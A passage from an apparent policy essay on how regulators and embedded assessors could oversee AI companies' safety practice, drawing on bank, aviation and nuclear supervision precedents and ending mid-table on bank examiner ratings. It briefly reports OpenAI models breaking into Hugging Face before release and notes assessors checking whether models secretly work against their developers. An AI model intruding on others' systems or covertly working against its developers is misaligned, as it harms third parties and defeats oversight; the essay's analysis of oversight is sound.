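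Many of these leaders then handled the information in ways that made it nearly useless. Some sorted comments into categories, counted them and looked for agreement between sources before taking them seriously. This made the information more reliable, but it removed whatever was unusual about a remark and ruled out any warning sign that only one nurse had noticed. Others picked stories to illustrate the statistics at board meetings, and stories chosen for that purpose rarely contradict the statistics.

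Martin, McKee and Dixon-Woods preferred a less comfortable approach, in which leaders look for people who see things differently and use what they hear to question their own assumptions. In an earlier study of the health service, Dixon-Woods and other researchers distinguished "problem-sensing" managers from "comfort-seeking" ones, who gather information mainly to reassure themselves.

Suppose a tester at Pellworth tells a visiting director, "We used to argue about strange results. Now we just file them." A comfort-seeking director might ask how many other employees have complained, and hear that nobody has. A problem-sensing director would ask to see the last strange result that anybody argued about, and ask when the argument happened. The director can ask this however few employees agree with the tester.

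The hospital study relied on what leaders said about their own habits, and the researchers did not test whether patients were safer where managers listened better. The study is good evidence of how organisations waste soft information, but not of how accurately such information predicts harm.

### Psychologists in Dutch boardrooms

The Dutch central bank made this kind of listening a regular part of supervision. After the 2008 financial crisis, it concluded that it needed to understand how banks' leaders made decisions, as well as examine the banks' capital and controls. In 2011 it set up a team that included organisational psychologists to review behaviour and culture at banks, insurers and pension funds.

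The central bank described its methods in *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015). Before a review of a board, supervisors read its minutes and other documents and often ask directors to complete a questionnaire. They then interview the directors one at a time and sit in on a meeting to see who speaks and what happens when someone disagrees. Afterwards they compare what they read, heard and saw, look for the causes of any pattern, and discuss the results with the board. If they find a serious problem, they can ask for changes and check later whether the board made them.

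The reviews found problems such as dominant chief executives, directors who seldom challenged proposals, and groups that avoided conflict or agreed too quickly. None of these would show up on a balance sheet until a bad decision had lost money. At OpenAI in 2023, a reviewer with the same powers could have interviewed the directors and Sam Altman separately, so the directors would not have had to start an inquiry they feared he would obstruct.

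These methods are open to serious objections. Directors know they are being watched and can stage a good debate for an afternoon. Two psychologists might disagree about whether a chief executive is dominant or merely decisive, and a bank that rejects their conclusion has no financial ratio to dispute. The central bank's own account relies heavily on cases it chose and doesn't compare reviewed banks with similar unreviewed ones, so it doesn't establish how often the reviews were right or whether they prevented losses.

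Combining several methods partly answers the first objection, because a director who performs well in the observed meeting may still say in private that the usual meetings are different. The other two objections are harder to answer, but they matter less when the supervisor responds first with a conversation rather than a penalty.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine AI companies' safety and security practices as a whole. It argues that testing a model in isolation can give the wrong idea of the risk, which also depends on the computing hardware and on how the company makes decisions. A model can also do harm before it is released, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Auditors would therefore look at how companies use models internally, protect information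 and decide what is safe enough, and compare these practices with each company's own policies, the law and industry best practice.

To do that, auditors would need access to the models, governance records, details of how the company divides its computing power, and interviews with staff. At Pellworth, they could compare the minutes of launch meetings with what the testers remember. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria instead of just confirming tests the company has selected. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Boards and executives would receive the full report even where the public version had gaps, so directors would have information that their managers had not filtered.

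The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine risks across the whole organisation. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice. A regulator reading a favourable audit should therefore ask which level it reached, because at the lower levels the auditors may have taken the company's word on the matter that worries the regulator.

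Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. Automated checks would track the fastest changes, and major releases and serious incidents would prompt a new review. Auditors would return periodically to slower-moving matters such as governance and safety culture. But Pellworth's testing shrank from six weeks to one week over two years, and within days a reorganisation can change who dares to object. Auditors should probably treat a merger of the testing and product teams as a reason to come back early, as they would a new model.

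Several of the proposal's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now do this sort of work, so they stand to benefit from more of it. They also have useful experience of what companies withhold. Their paper warns that audits could become a box-ticking exercise and recommends a separate body to audit the auditors.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded assessors have started to do some of this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have company equipment, a workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* notes.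 Anthropic gives less access and narrower publishing rights to the other evaluators it works with, including the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each for a defined task. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays before publication. Altman had promised "employee-like access" two months earlier, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, states that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the pilot deserves credit because it was voluntary, but that it falls short of Altman's promise.

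| Assessor and company | What it examines | Notable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Broadest access; no veto, but some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; findings from staff conversations need confirmation |
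| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

All four tasks at OpenAI centre on models, or on the tests and monitors OpenAI applies to them. An assessor might notice that staff are exhausted or that managers discourage follow-up tests, but is not assigned to investigate either. This is a weakness by Apollo Research's own reasoning. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a company's habits and controls, including how it responds to worrying behaviour, can affect the risk as much as the model does. The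 METR team at Anthropic has a wider task. Dario Amodei wrote in September that embedded evaluators should "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents.

The first detailed results came from Anthropic and concerned the speed of research. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data and employee surveys and interviewed about 15 people, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Most of this work took place before the October announcement, so METR may now have more access.

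METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and list the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

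Redactions of that kind serve a legitimate purpose when the subject is how to build better models, but they would be much harder to justify for facts about safety practice. A rival gains little from learning that Pellworth's testers had one week, or that nobody investigated nine odd results. Redacting details of a security weakness is easier to justify, but the assessor could leave out how the weakness works and still report how long managers had known about it.

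METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for models that speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put its central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". The public statement matched the estimate but left out the doubt, and an outsider with only the published report could not have noticed the omission. This makes the case a small success for on-site access.

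### How far to trust what an observer hears

Whom an assessor can interview matters more than how many people it interviews. If one employee in ten at a company knows about a particular lapse, fifteen interviews with randomly chosen employees have a 79% chance of including someone who knows. If only one in a hundred knows, the chance falls to 14%. An assessor can do far better by interviewing the people who run the tests, but a company that chooses the interviewees can reduce the chance to almost zero.

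OpenAI's terms restrict assessors' conversations with its employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

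OpenAI has a reasonable interest in knowing who discusses its secrets with outsiders. But the rule discourages the employees who have something to volunteer, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three researchers, one of whom linked his dismissal to his contact with METR. California's SB 53 does not protect such conversations. A company could reduce this effect by letting any employee talk privately to an assessor about safety, while still barring disclosure of specific technical secrets.

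Apollo also may not publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule prevents one employee's mistake from becoming a public accusation, but it restricts soft information most. Suppose five testers separately tell Apollo that their manager sighs and looks at the clock whenever they ask for more time. No document records this, and OpenAI might decline to confirm it. Apollo could then disclose that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it could not report what the testers had described.

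The board may be able to learn more than the public. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release, and can take disputes about access or redactions directly to that committee. If all embedded assessors had that right, the committee could hear what the five testers said even though nobody could publish it. Transluce also plans to publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined. If a company repeatedly refused to answer questions about testing time, outsiders could treat the refusals as a qualitative warning sign.

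A longer stay makes it harder for people to shape their answers. Staff can prepare for an interview, and a manager can run one model meeting, but few teams could keep up an act through four months of launches and late nights. Bank supervisors also have evidence that examiners learn more by being on site. An assessor can further reduce rehearsed answers by asking about particular events. Loyal staff are likely to say yes to "Do you have enough time?", but they would find it harder to give a stock answer to "What did you leave unfinished last Thursday?"

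The longer observers stay, the more they may come to see the company as its staff do. Dennis Veltrop and Jakob de Haan (2014) studied supervisors at the Dutch central bank and found that those with longer previous careers in finance identified more strongly with the industry, and that supervisors who identified more strongly with it tended to do weaker supervisory work. The AI evaluator METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

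That objection is a serious one, even though METR has disagreed with Anthropic and so doesn't simply repeat the company's position. Disagreeing about a threshold is easier when both sides accept that the current risk is low. Having to report that people it knew were neglecting their duties would be a harder test of METR's independence. METR takes no payment from the companies for its risk assessments, which removes one source of pressure, but friendships and reputations could still influence its assessors. OpenAI's arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A second team could also help by reading the assessors' notes without meeting the company's staff, because people who had not sat through the earlier conversations might still be surprised by what was said.

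Staffing also limits what observers can see. METR's work on the 11-week study amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Even six people can't attend every launch meeting at a large company. They would probably learn more about erosion by following one release from its first test to its launch than by looking briefly at every release.

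The most basic weakness is that assessors are present only because the companies agree to it. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that evaluators "have to stay on their good side" to keep their access. Some outside testers said companies now gave them days instead of weeks with a new model. An assessor in that position might soften a paragraph to protect next year's access, and might sincerely believe this serves safety, since a replacement could be less careful. Contracts could reduce the pressure by fixing the length of the stay and requiring a company to explain publicly why it ended one early. Resident bank examiners, whom Anthropic has cited as a model, don't need such a clause because a bank can't remove them over a report it dislikes.

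## Regulators that acted before a measure was breached

Bank examiners report to a supervisor that can act on what they find, even when the bank meets every financial requirement. Regulators of banks, aircraft and nuclear plants have all restricted companies, or raised their costs, because they distrusted how the companies managed risk. Most of these companies had already harmed customers or had an accident, so the cases are better precedents for acting when no limit has been breached than for acting before any harm has occurred.

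### Extra capital for Commonwealth Bank and ANZ

In August 2017 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, announced an inquiry into governance, culture and accountability at Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest financial institution. Years of scandals had prompted it. *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) lists six, including loans mis-sold in 2008, insurance that used an outdated definition of a heart attack, and breaches of money-laundering rules that had put the bank in court. APRA (2018) described the bank as well capitalised and financially sound on the day it acted.

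The three panel members and their team worked for just over six months. They interviewed more than 90 current and former directors and staff, read over 10,000 documents and sent a 61-question survey to nearly 10,000 employees, of whom about 6,000 replied. They also held focus groups with around 110 managers, picked at random so that the bank could not select its most loyal people.

Laker and colleagues concluded that continued financial success had "dulled the senses of the institution". Managers tolerated late repairs, closed some audit issues too early, and excused bad results because staff had meant well. The system for managing operational risk "worked better on paper than in practice". Because the bank had not suffered a large loss from such risks, people who warned about them were less likely to be heard. Much of this would also describe Pellworth.

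APRA used a fairly mild legal power. Section 18A of the Banking Act lets it accept a written promise from a bank and then enforce it, and APRA's *Enforceable Undertaking* (2018) records that Commonwealth Bank offered one. The bank had 60 days to agree a repair plan with APRA, with an executive answerable for each item. It also had to appoint an independent reviewer, approved by APRA, to report every three months, according to Commonwealth Bank (2018). Meanwhile, APRA raised the bank's minimum capital by A$1 billion until it had dealt with the panel's recommendations to APRA's satisfaction. This cut the bank's core capital ratio by 0.27 percentage points, to 9.8%, according to Risk.net's *Commonwealth Bank hit by A$1bn op risk add-on*.

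APRA (2020) halved the extra requirement because the bank had made progress. APRA (2022) removed the rest after checking for itself that the repairs were likely to last. A later review, Promontory's *RAP Sustainability Review* (2026), found that they had lasted. That finding is weaker evidence than it appears because Promontory, a consultancy, had already certified the repairs as complete when it was the independent reviewer. It also prepared the new review for the bank and relied on information the bank supplied.

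Critics thought APRA had let the bank off. The World Socialist Web Site (2018) called the undertaking "worthless" and noted that A$1 billion was an insignificant part of the bank's A$64 billion in capital. The extra capital was a small punishment, because the bank kept the money. If shareholders' capital costs a bank five percentage points a year more than borrowing, an extra A$1 billion costs it A$50 million a year, or about 0.5% of Commonwealth Bank's annual profit at the time. But APRA was trying to get the bank to fix its problems. Punishment for specific violations came through the money-laundering case, which the bank settled for A$700 million in June 2018.

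A less obvious weakness is that one panel member, John Laker, had chaired APRA until 2014, and some of the scandals happened while he was responsible for supervising the bank. APRA staff also did much of the fieldwork. The panel's task was to examine the bank, so its report does not settle whether APRA could have acted sooner.

APRA acted earlier against another large bank, ANZ. In 2019 it added A$500 million to ANZ's capital requirement over operational risk. It added another A$250 million in 2024, after serious problems with staff conduct and risk management emerged in the bank's trading business. APRA also made ANZ commission an independent review, which warned that the same shortcomings might exist elsewhere in the bank. In April 2025, APRA increased the total to A$1 billion and accepted a court-enforceable undertaking from ANZ (APRA, 2025).

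APRA's chair, John Lonsdale, said the regulator was not prepared to wait for a serious problem to materialise. He called ANZ financially sound, but said APRA had seen similar weaknesses lead to serious trouble at other banks. This is the clearest statement by any of these regulators that it was acting on a forecast, although the trading problems had already occurred. Lonsdale's comparison also leaves out any banks that had these weaknesses and avoided serious trouble.

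ANZ had to find the root causes, write a plan and pay for an independent reviewer. A named senior executive or committee chair must confirm in writing that the work is done, and executives' pay depends partly on completing it. APRA approved the plan in November 2025, according to ANZ (2025). The extra capital requirement stays until APRA is satisfied.

One objection to capital add-ons is that ANZ had one for almost six years without fixing its risk culture. A bank can come to treat a modest cost as a normal expense, which is itself a kind of normalization. APRA responded by raising the cost and widening the review. The method can work eventually, since a third bank, Westpac, completed a similar programme and APRA announced in October 2025 that it would remove the last A$500 million of the bank's add-on (APRA, 2025).

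### The cap on Wells Fargo

The Federal Reserve acted much more harshly against Wells Fargo, again after a scandal. On 2 February 2018 it barred the bank from growing beyond its end-of-2017 assets of about $1.95 trillion. In September 2016 regulators and the Los Angeles City Attorney had fined the bank $185 million for opening roughly 1.5 million accounts without customers' permission, as The WBK Firm's *The Federal Reserve Imposes Limits on a National Bank’s Growth* recounts. Abuses in its car loan and mortgage businesses came to light later.

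Wells Fargo was not short of capital when regulators limited its growth. In American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?*, the consultant Karen Petrou explained that regulators had often restricted the growth of banks that were short of capital, but had not done so before over consumer abuses and weak controls.

The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) states that Wells Fargo pursued sales and growth without adequate risk management. It cites weaknesses that Federal Reserve supervisors had already found and the bank had not fully corrected, along with earlier orders from two other agencies. The Federal Reserve published no report like the Australian panel's. No court tested the evidence, because the bank agreed to the order and gave up its right to a hearing and to judicial review.

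The Federal Reserve acted under section 8(b) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which covers unsafe or unsound banking practices, and made every director sign the order. *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (Federal Reserve, 2018) states that the bank could go on taking deposits and making loans below the cap, and that four directors would leave within the year. The Federal Reserve also criticised individuals. The law firm Paul Weiss quotes a letter telling the former chairman, John Stumpf, that he had "resisted attempts by other directors to hold executives accountable".

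To have the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to write plans for better board oversight and risk management, get them approved, carry them out and pass a review by outside experts acceptable to the regulator. The rest of the order would end only after a second outside review of whether the improvements worked and would last. Two reviews made sense because a bank can introduce a new procedure in a few months but needs longer to show that staff follow it.

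The chief executive, Tim Sloan, told analysts on the first evening that the bank might meet the requirements by 30 September 2018, but it took until 2025. The Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order* is dated 30 May of that year. The Federal Reserve (2025) said it had done its own assessment as well as reading the outside reviews. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the remaining requirements in March.

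Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020) estimated that the cap cost the bank about $4 billion in profit in its first two and a half years. Siddharth Vij, a finance professor who co-wrote a study of the cap, told Muccigrosso (2025), in *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends*, that the bank had lost 2.2% of aggregate bank deposits because of the cap, and that many of these had gone to regional banks. An AI regulator that limited one careful company whose safety practices were slipping would have to consider that customers might likewise move to a rival with worse safeguards.

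It is harder to say how well the cap worked. Wells Fargo eventually satisfied its regulator, but in September 2021, more than three years into the cap, regulators fined it $250 million and cited continued problems in its mortgage division. In December 2022 the bank agreed to a $3.7 billion settlement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose director complained that new products and growth plans had delayed reform. Dodd Frank Update reports that the regulator also relaxed the cap during the pandemic by not counting emergency loans to small businesses towards the limit.

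David Zaring, a professor at the Wharton School, made the most serious criticism. He accepted that Wells Fargo's practices were deficient, but told American Banker that good risk management is subjective, and that a regulator could use this reasoning against any bank at any time. Greg Baer, who led a trade group for large banks, asked how stopping Wells Fargo from opening branches made it any safer. Thomas Hoenig, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, replied that opening false accounts was a serious offence and that the regulator needed to tell all large banks to watch their culture and incentives. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a letter that the bank had not made meaningful reforms and should stay under the cap.

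Hoenig's argument justifies a severe response to Wells Fargo, but it does not address Zaring's complaint that outsiders could not tell what the bank still had to do. In the United States, supervisory findings about a bank are confidential. APRA published 35 recommendations for Commonwealth Bank, which let outsiders dispute its judgment even though publication did not make that judgment objective. The Federal Reserve could have published a similar list without lowering its standard.

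### A ceiling on 737 MAX production

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Four key bolts were missing, according to Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production to 42 planes* (2025). The plane landed safely. The next day the FAA, the American aviation regulator, grounded 171 similar aircraft.

Grounding dealt with the immediate danger, but not with the factory that had sent out a plane without its bolts. On 24 January the FAA (2024) told Boeing it would not allow any expansion of MAX production. The ceiling was 38 planes a month, the rate at which Boeing had been trying to stabilise its output before increasing it, according to Air Freight News. The FAA also blocked a new assembly line at Everett, near Seattle. This was not early action, since it came 19 days after the accident and about five years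 after the second of two fatal MAX crashes, but no rule stated how many planes a month Boeing could safely build.

The FAA set the limit first and gathered most of its evidence afterwards. It put more inspectors in the factories and carried out a special audit, in which Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks on its production of the MAX, as The New York Times reported that March. In February, the agency also told Boeing to produce a comprehensive plan to reset its safety culture, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). Setting the limit first was easier to defend here than it would have been at a bank, because Boeing could keep producing at its existing pace while the inspectors worked.

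Boeing makes aircraft under a production certificate that the FAA can change or withdraw, so the agency did not have to prove in advance that faster production would cause an accident. FAA administrator Mike Whitaker said the production limit would stay until the agency was satisfied that "the quality control issues uncovered during this process are resolved", according to SupplyChainBrain. The agency used its own inspectors, not an outside reviewer, to decide this. It had set the limit on judgment, but it then had six production measures from Boeing's repair plan to help it judge the recovery, including hours of rework and the number of jobs still unfinished when a plane moved down the line.

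The FAA's cap on 737 Max production, 38 jets a month, had little effect for much of 2024. Investigations and a strike of almost eight weeks kept output well below it, as Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* notes, and Boeing reached the cap only in the second quarter of 2025. Yamat and Funk (2025) report that the FAA raised it to 42 that October, after inspectors had reviewed the production lines. The agency kept a strong presence on the factory floor, while Boeing was already planning to build 47 a month, according to Manufacturing Today's *737 Max production climbs as FAA signals confidence in Boeing*.

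The main complaint about the production limit was that it harmed other companies because of Boeing's mistakes. Southwest Airlines cut the number of planes it expected to receive in 2024, and suppliers that had prepared for faster production had to wait, according to Lincoln Daily News' *FAA halt to Boeing MAX production expansion to hit airlines, suppliers*. A monthly limit also doesn't ensure that workers install every bolt. The FAA's best reply is that the limit removed the incentive to rush, because Boeing managers could no longer raise output above it by skipping inspections, and the quickest way to get it raised was to satisfy the inspectors.

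### Letters about fear in nuclear plants

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can intervene when staff are afraid to report problems, even if the equipment works. In its 2011 policy statement on safety culture, the NRC said it expects nuclear companies to maintain a workplace where people feel free to raise concerns. If it concludes that workers at a plant believe managers suppress or ignore concerns, it can publish a "chilling effect letter" asking the company to explain how it will fix this.

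In March 2016 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent the Tennessee Valley Authority a "chilled work environment" letter about its Watts Bar plant. Inspectors had found that control room operators feared retaliation if they raised safety concerns, and that managers outside the control room had too much influence over operators' decisions. The evidence came largely from what operators told the inspectors. There had been no nuclear accident. The NRC later proposed fines of about $900,000 for violations connected with a reactor start-up in November 2015, including giving its inspectors inaccurate information.

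The policy statement is not a binding rule, and the letter did not shut the plant. Retaliation against staff who raise safety concerns is illegal, but the NRC can send a letter about a climate of fear without first proving retaliation. If a letter is not enough, the NRC can issue an order. In 2017 the Tennessee Valley Authority agreed to an order that required further action on its work environment. The NRC keeps checking, partly by interviewing staff again, until it is satisfied that they are willing to raise concerns.

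The NRC went much further at the Millstone plant in Connecticut in the 1990s. Workers had complained for years that the owner punished people who raised safety concerns. An NRC review group examined how the company and the agency itself had handled a decade of such complaints, and found an unhealthy work environment that did not tolerate dissent. Millstone's three reactors were already shut because of technical and licensing problems when the NRC ordered the owner, in October 1996, to hire an independent organisation to oversee how it treated employees' concerns. One reactor never restarted. The other two restarted in 1998 and 1999, after the NRC had considered that organisation's findings as well as the technical repairs.

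Nuclear companies objected for years that a regulator that judged culture would end up judging how managers run their business. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Congress's auditors urged the NRC in 2004 to develop a way of assessing safety culture. The NRC had its own doubts and resisted, but it added safety culture to its regular oversight of plants in 2006.

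Fear of retaliation suits this kind of judgment better than culture in general. An operator who wrongly believes that managers will punish him still keeps quiet, so the regulator can ask the company to address his fear without first deciding whether it is justified. A sound company that receives the letter has to do little more than reply publicly and go through some uncomfortable interviews. But frightened staff may not talk to inspectors either, which would make the worst plants look healthy.

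### A cost that ends with the repair

The chilling effect letter could come earliest, since it requires only credible signs that people are afraid to speak. The other measures came later.

| Case | What had already happened | What had not happened | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | Years of mis-selling and a money-laundering case | A shortage of capital | 4 years 5 months |
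| ANZ | Conduct problems in its trading business | A threat to its finances | Since 2019, with two increases |
| Wells Fargo | About 1.5 million unauthorised accounts | A shortage of capital | 7 years 4 months for the cap |
| Boeing | Two fatal crashes and the door-plug failure | A death from the door-plug failure | 21 months until the first easing |
| Watts Bar | Staff afraid to raise concerns | A nuclear accident | More than a year, with an order in 2017 |

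The banking regulators and the NRC at Millstone all followed roughly the same steps. They investigated or relied on earlier investigations, imposed a cost or a limit, and lifted it when an independent reviewer and their own staff agreed that the company had fixed the problems. The FAA took the first two steps in the opposite order and did not use an outside reviewer.

This design suits uncertain judgments because a sound company can get out of the measure sooner than one whose practice is eroding. Of the 130 invented companies that showed one warning sign, 90 were sound. Suppose a regulator makes each of the 130 pay 2 a month until a reviewer is satisfied, which takes three months at a sound company and two years at an eroding one. Each sound company would pay 6 and each eroding one 48, whereas a single fine of 20 would cost them all the same. In total, the sound companies would pay 540 under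 the temporary measure and 1,800 under the fine.

The advantage disappears if the review takes two years for everyone. In the Wells Fargo case, the regulator and the bank badly misjudged the time needed, although outsiders don't know how much of the delay was the bank's fault. An AI regulator could reduce the risk of such delays by publishing what the company must show, setting itself a deadline to answer, and letting the company appeal if the deadline passes.

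The reviewer is also not fully independent, because the company usually pays it. Promontory reviewed Commonwealth Bank's repairs and has since reported on ANZ's. A firm that depends on such work may not want a reputation for giving its clients bad reviews, even if the regulator approves its appointment. The regulators' own checks partly correct for this, but an AI regulator without the staff to check would rely heavily on whoever the company hired.

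Each measure has a rough equivalent in AI. A regulator could require Pellworth to test for at least four weeks before each release, which, like extra capital, would give the company a margin for error. It could stop Pellworth from training a larger model than its last one while customers kept using the existing models, as Wells Fargo's customers kept using the bank. It could limit the number of major releases a year, as the FAA limited planes. Or it could publish a letter about the tester who has to explain what another week of testing would find. The letter would be the easiest place to start if the only evidence came from a few interviews.

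But a regulator would need leverage over the company to impose most of these. Banks, aircraft makers and nuclear operators need official permission to do business, so they have a strong reason to accept an order based on judgment. For example, Commonwealth Bank offered its undertaking and Wells Fargo consented to the cap. American AI companies need no comparable federal licence and could fight a similar order in court.

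### What AI authorities can do on judgment alone

The European Union comes closest to having these powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and other information from a company, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. A panel of scientists can prompt an evaluation by warning the office about a risk. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, meaning one that could cause large-scale harm across the Union, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. Where necessary, it can also restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

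"Serious and substantiated concern" is a matter of judgment that the Act does not tie to a score. The Commission can also accept commitments from a company and make them binding, much as APRA did with the Australian banks. But the concern must come from an evaluation of the model. If Pellworth's latest model passed the AI Office's tests, the office could not use this power merely because Pellworth's testers were exhausted and afraid to object.

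The EU's code of practice offers a way around part of this problem. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to promote a healthy risk culture, and the code's suggested evidence includes anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns. The AI Office could ask a signatory for the results, with the testers' answers shown separately. Because the code is voluntary, a poor survey would not in itself prove that a company had broken the law, but it could justify more questions.

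The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an investigation that began that summer. The FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC has long had the power to make such demands on suspicion, without first showing that anybody broke the law.

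To order a change, the FTC generally has to establish that a practice is unfair or deceptive. If Pellworth told customers that its safety team approved every launch when the team only gave advice, the FTC might well call that deceptive. If Pellworth said nothing and cut its testing from six weeks to one, the agency would have to show that the cut was likely to cause consumers substantial injury they could not reasonably avoid, and that its benefits did not outweigh the harm. Safety practices that loosen gradually would rarely provide such evidence before an accident.

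FTC settlements have often required companies to pay for regular outside assessments of their privacy or security for up to 20 years. A similar order would bring an outside reviewer into an AI company, but the requirement normally ends on a fixed date. A company that repaired its practice in one year would still be assessed for the full term unless the FTC agreed to change the order.

A draft federal bill would set a much higher bar for blocking a model. The government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic had been circulating the confidential draft in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

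There is a good argument for involving a court, because blocking a model can cost a company a lot of money and officials with the same evidence may disagree about whether to do it. A judge would make them explain their reasons and let the company answer, protections Wells Fargo gave up when it consented to its cap. But the word "imminent" is a problem, because when safety practice loosens over two years, the chance of a disaster may rise with every release without a disaster ever being imminent on a particular day. Neither Commonwealth Bank's complacency nor the fear in Watts Bar's control room would have met that test.

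After the door-plug failure, the FAA grounded planes that might be about to fail and put a milder limit on a factory it no longer trusted. Congress could similarly keep a demanding court test for blocking a model, but let a regulator impose smaller, temporary requirements based on weaker evidence. The regulator could then require Pellworth to test its next model for four weeks until a reviewer reported, without having to claim that a catastrophe was about to happen. Pellworth could challenge the requirement in court.

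## How well bank examiners' judgment has predicted trouble

A judge who heard Pellworth's challenge would probably ask how often judgments of this kind turn out to be right. Nobody has a record of that for AI companies, but there is one for bank examiners in the United States. They have rated thousands of banks for decades, and economists with access to the confidential ratings have compared them with what later happened to the banks.

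### What examiners rate

Examiners visit most American banks every 12 or 18 months. A lead examiner and a team read internal documents, evaluate the bank's loans and meet its managers. They then rate the bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, each from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). The initials give the system its name, CAMELS. The lead examiner gives the whole bank a composite rating, which doesn't have to be an average of the six ratings. A composite of 3 or worse brings much stricter supervision, and the rating also affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it can get approval for a merger.

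The capital rating starts from ratios that anyone can calculate. The management rating is the most subjective of the six and the closest to an assessment of safety culture. Examiners consider factors such as how well the board oversees the bank and "the extent of dominant influence or concentration of authority". Since 1996, examiners have had official guidance to give management special consideration when they choose the composite rating.

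Examiners can require a bank to fix something by sending its board a confidential, formal demand called a "matter requiring attention".

### Ratings in the years before a failure

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses more than 200,000 examinations of about 10,000 American banks from 2000 to 2023. Around 550 of those banks failed.

| Composite rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
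|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All banks | 32% | 57% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
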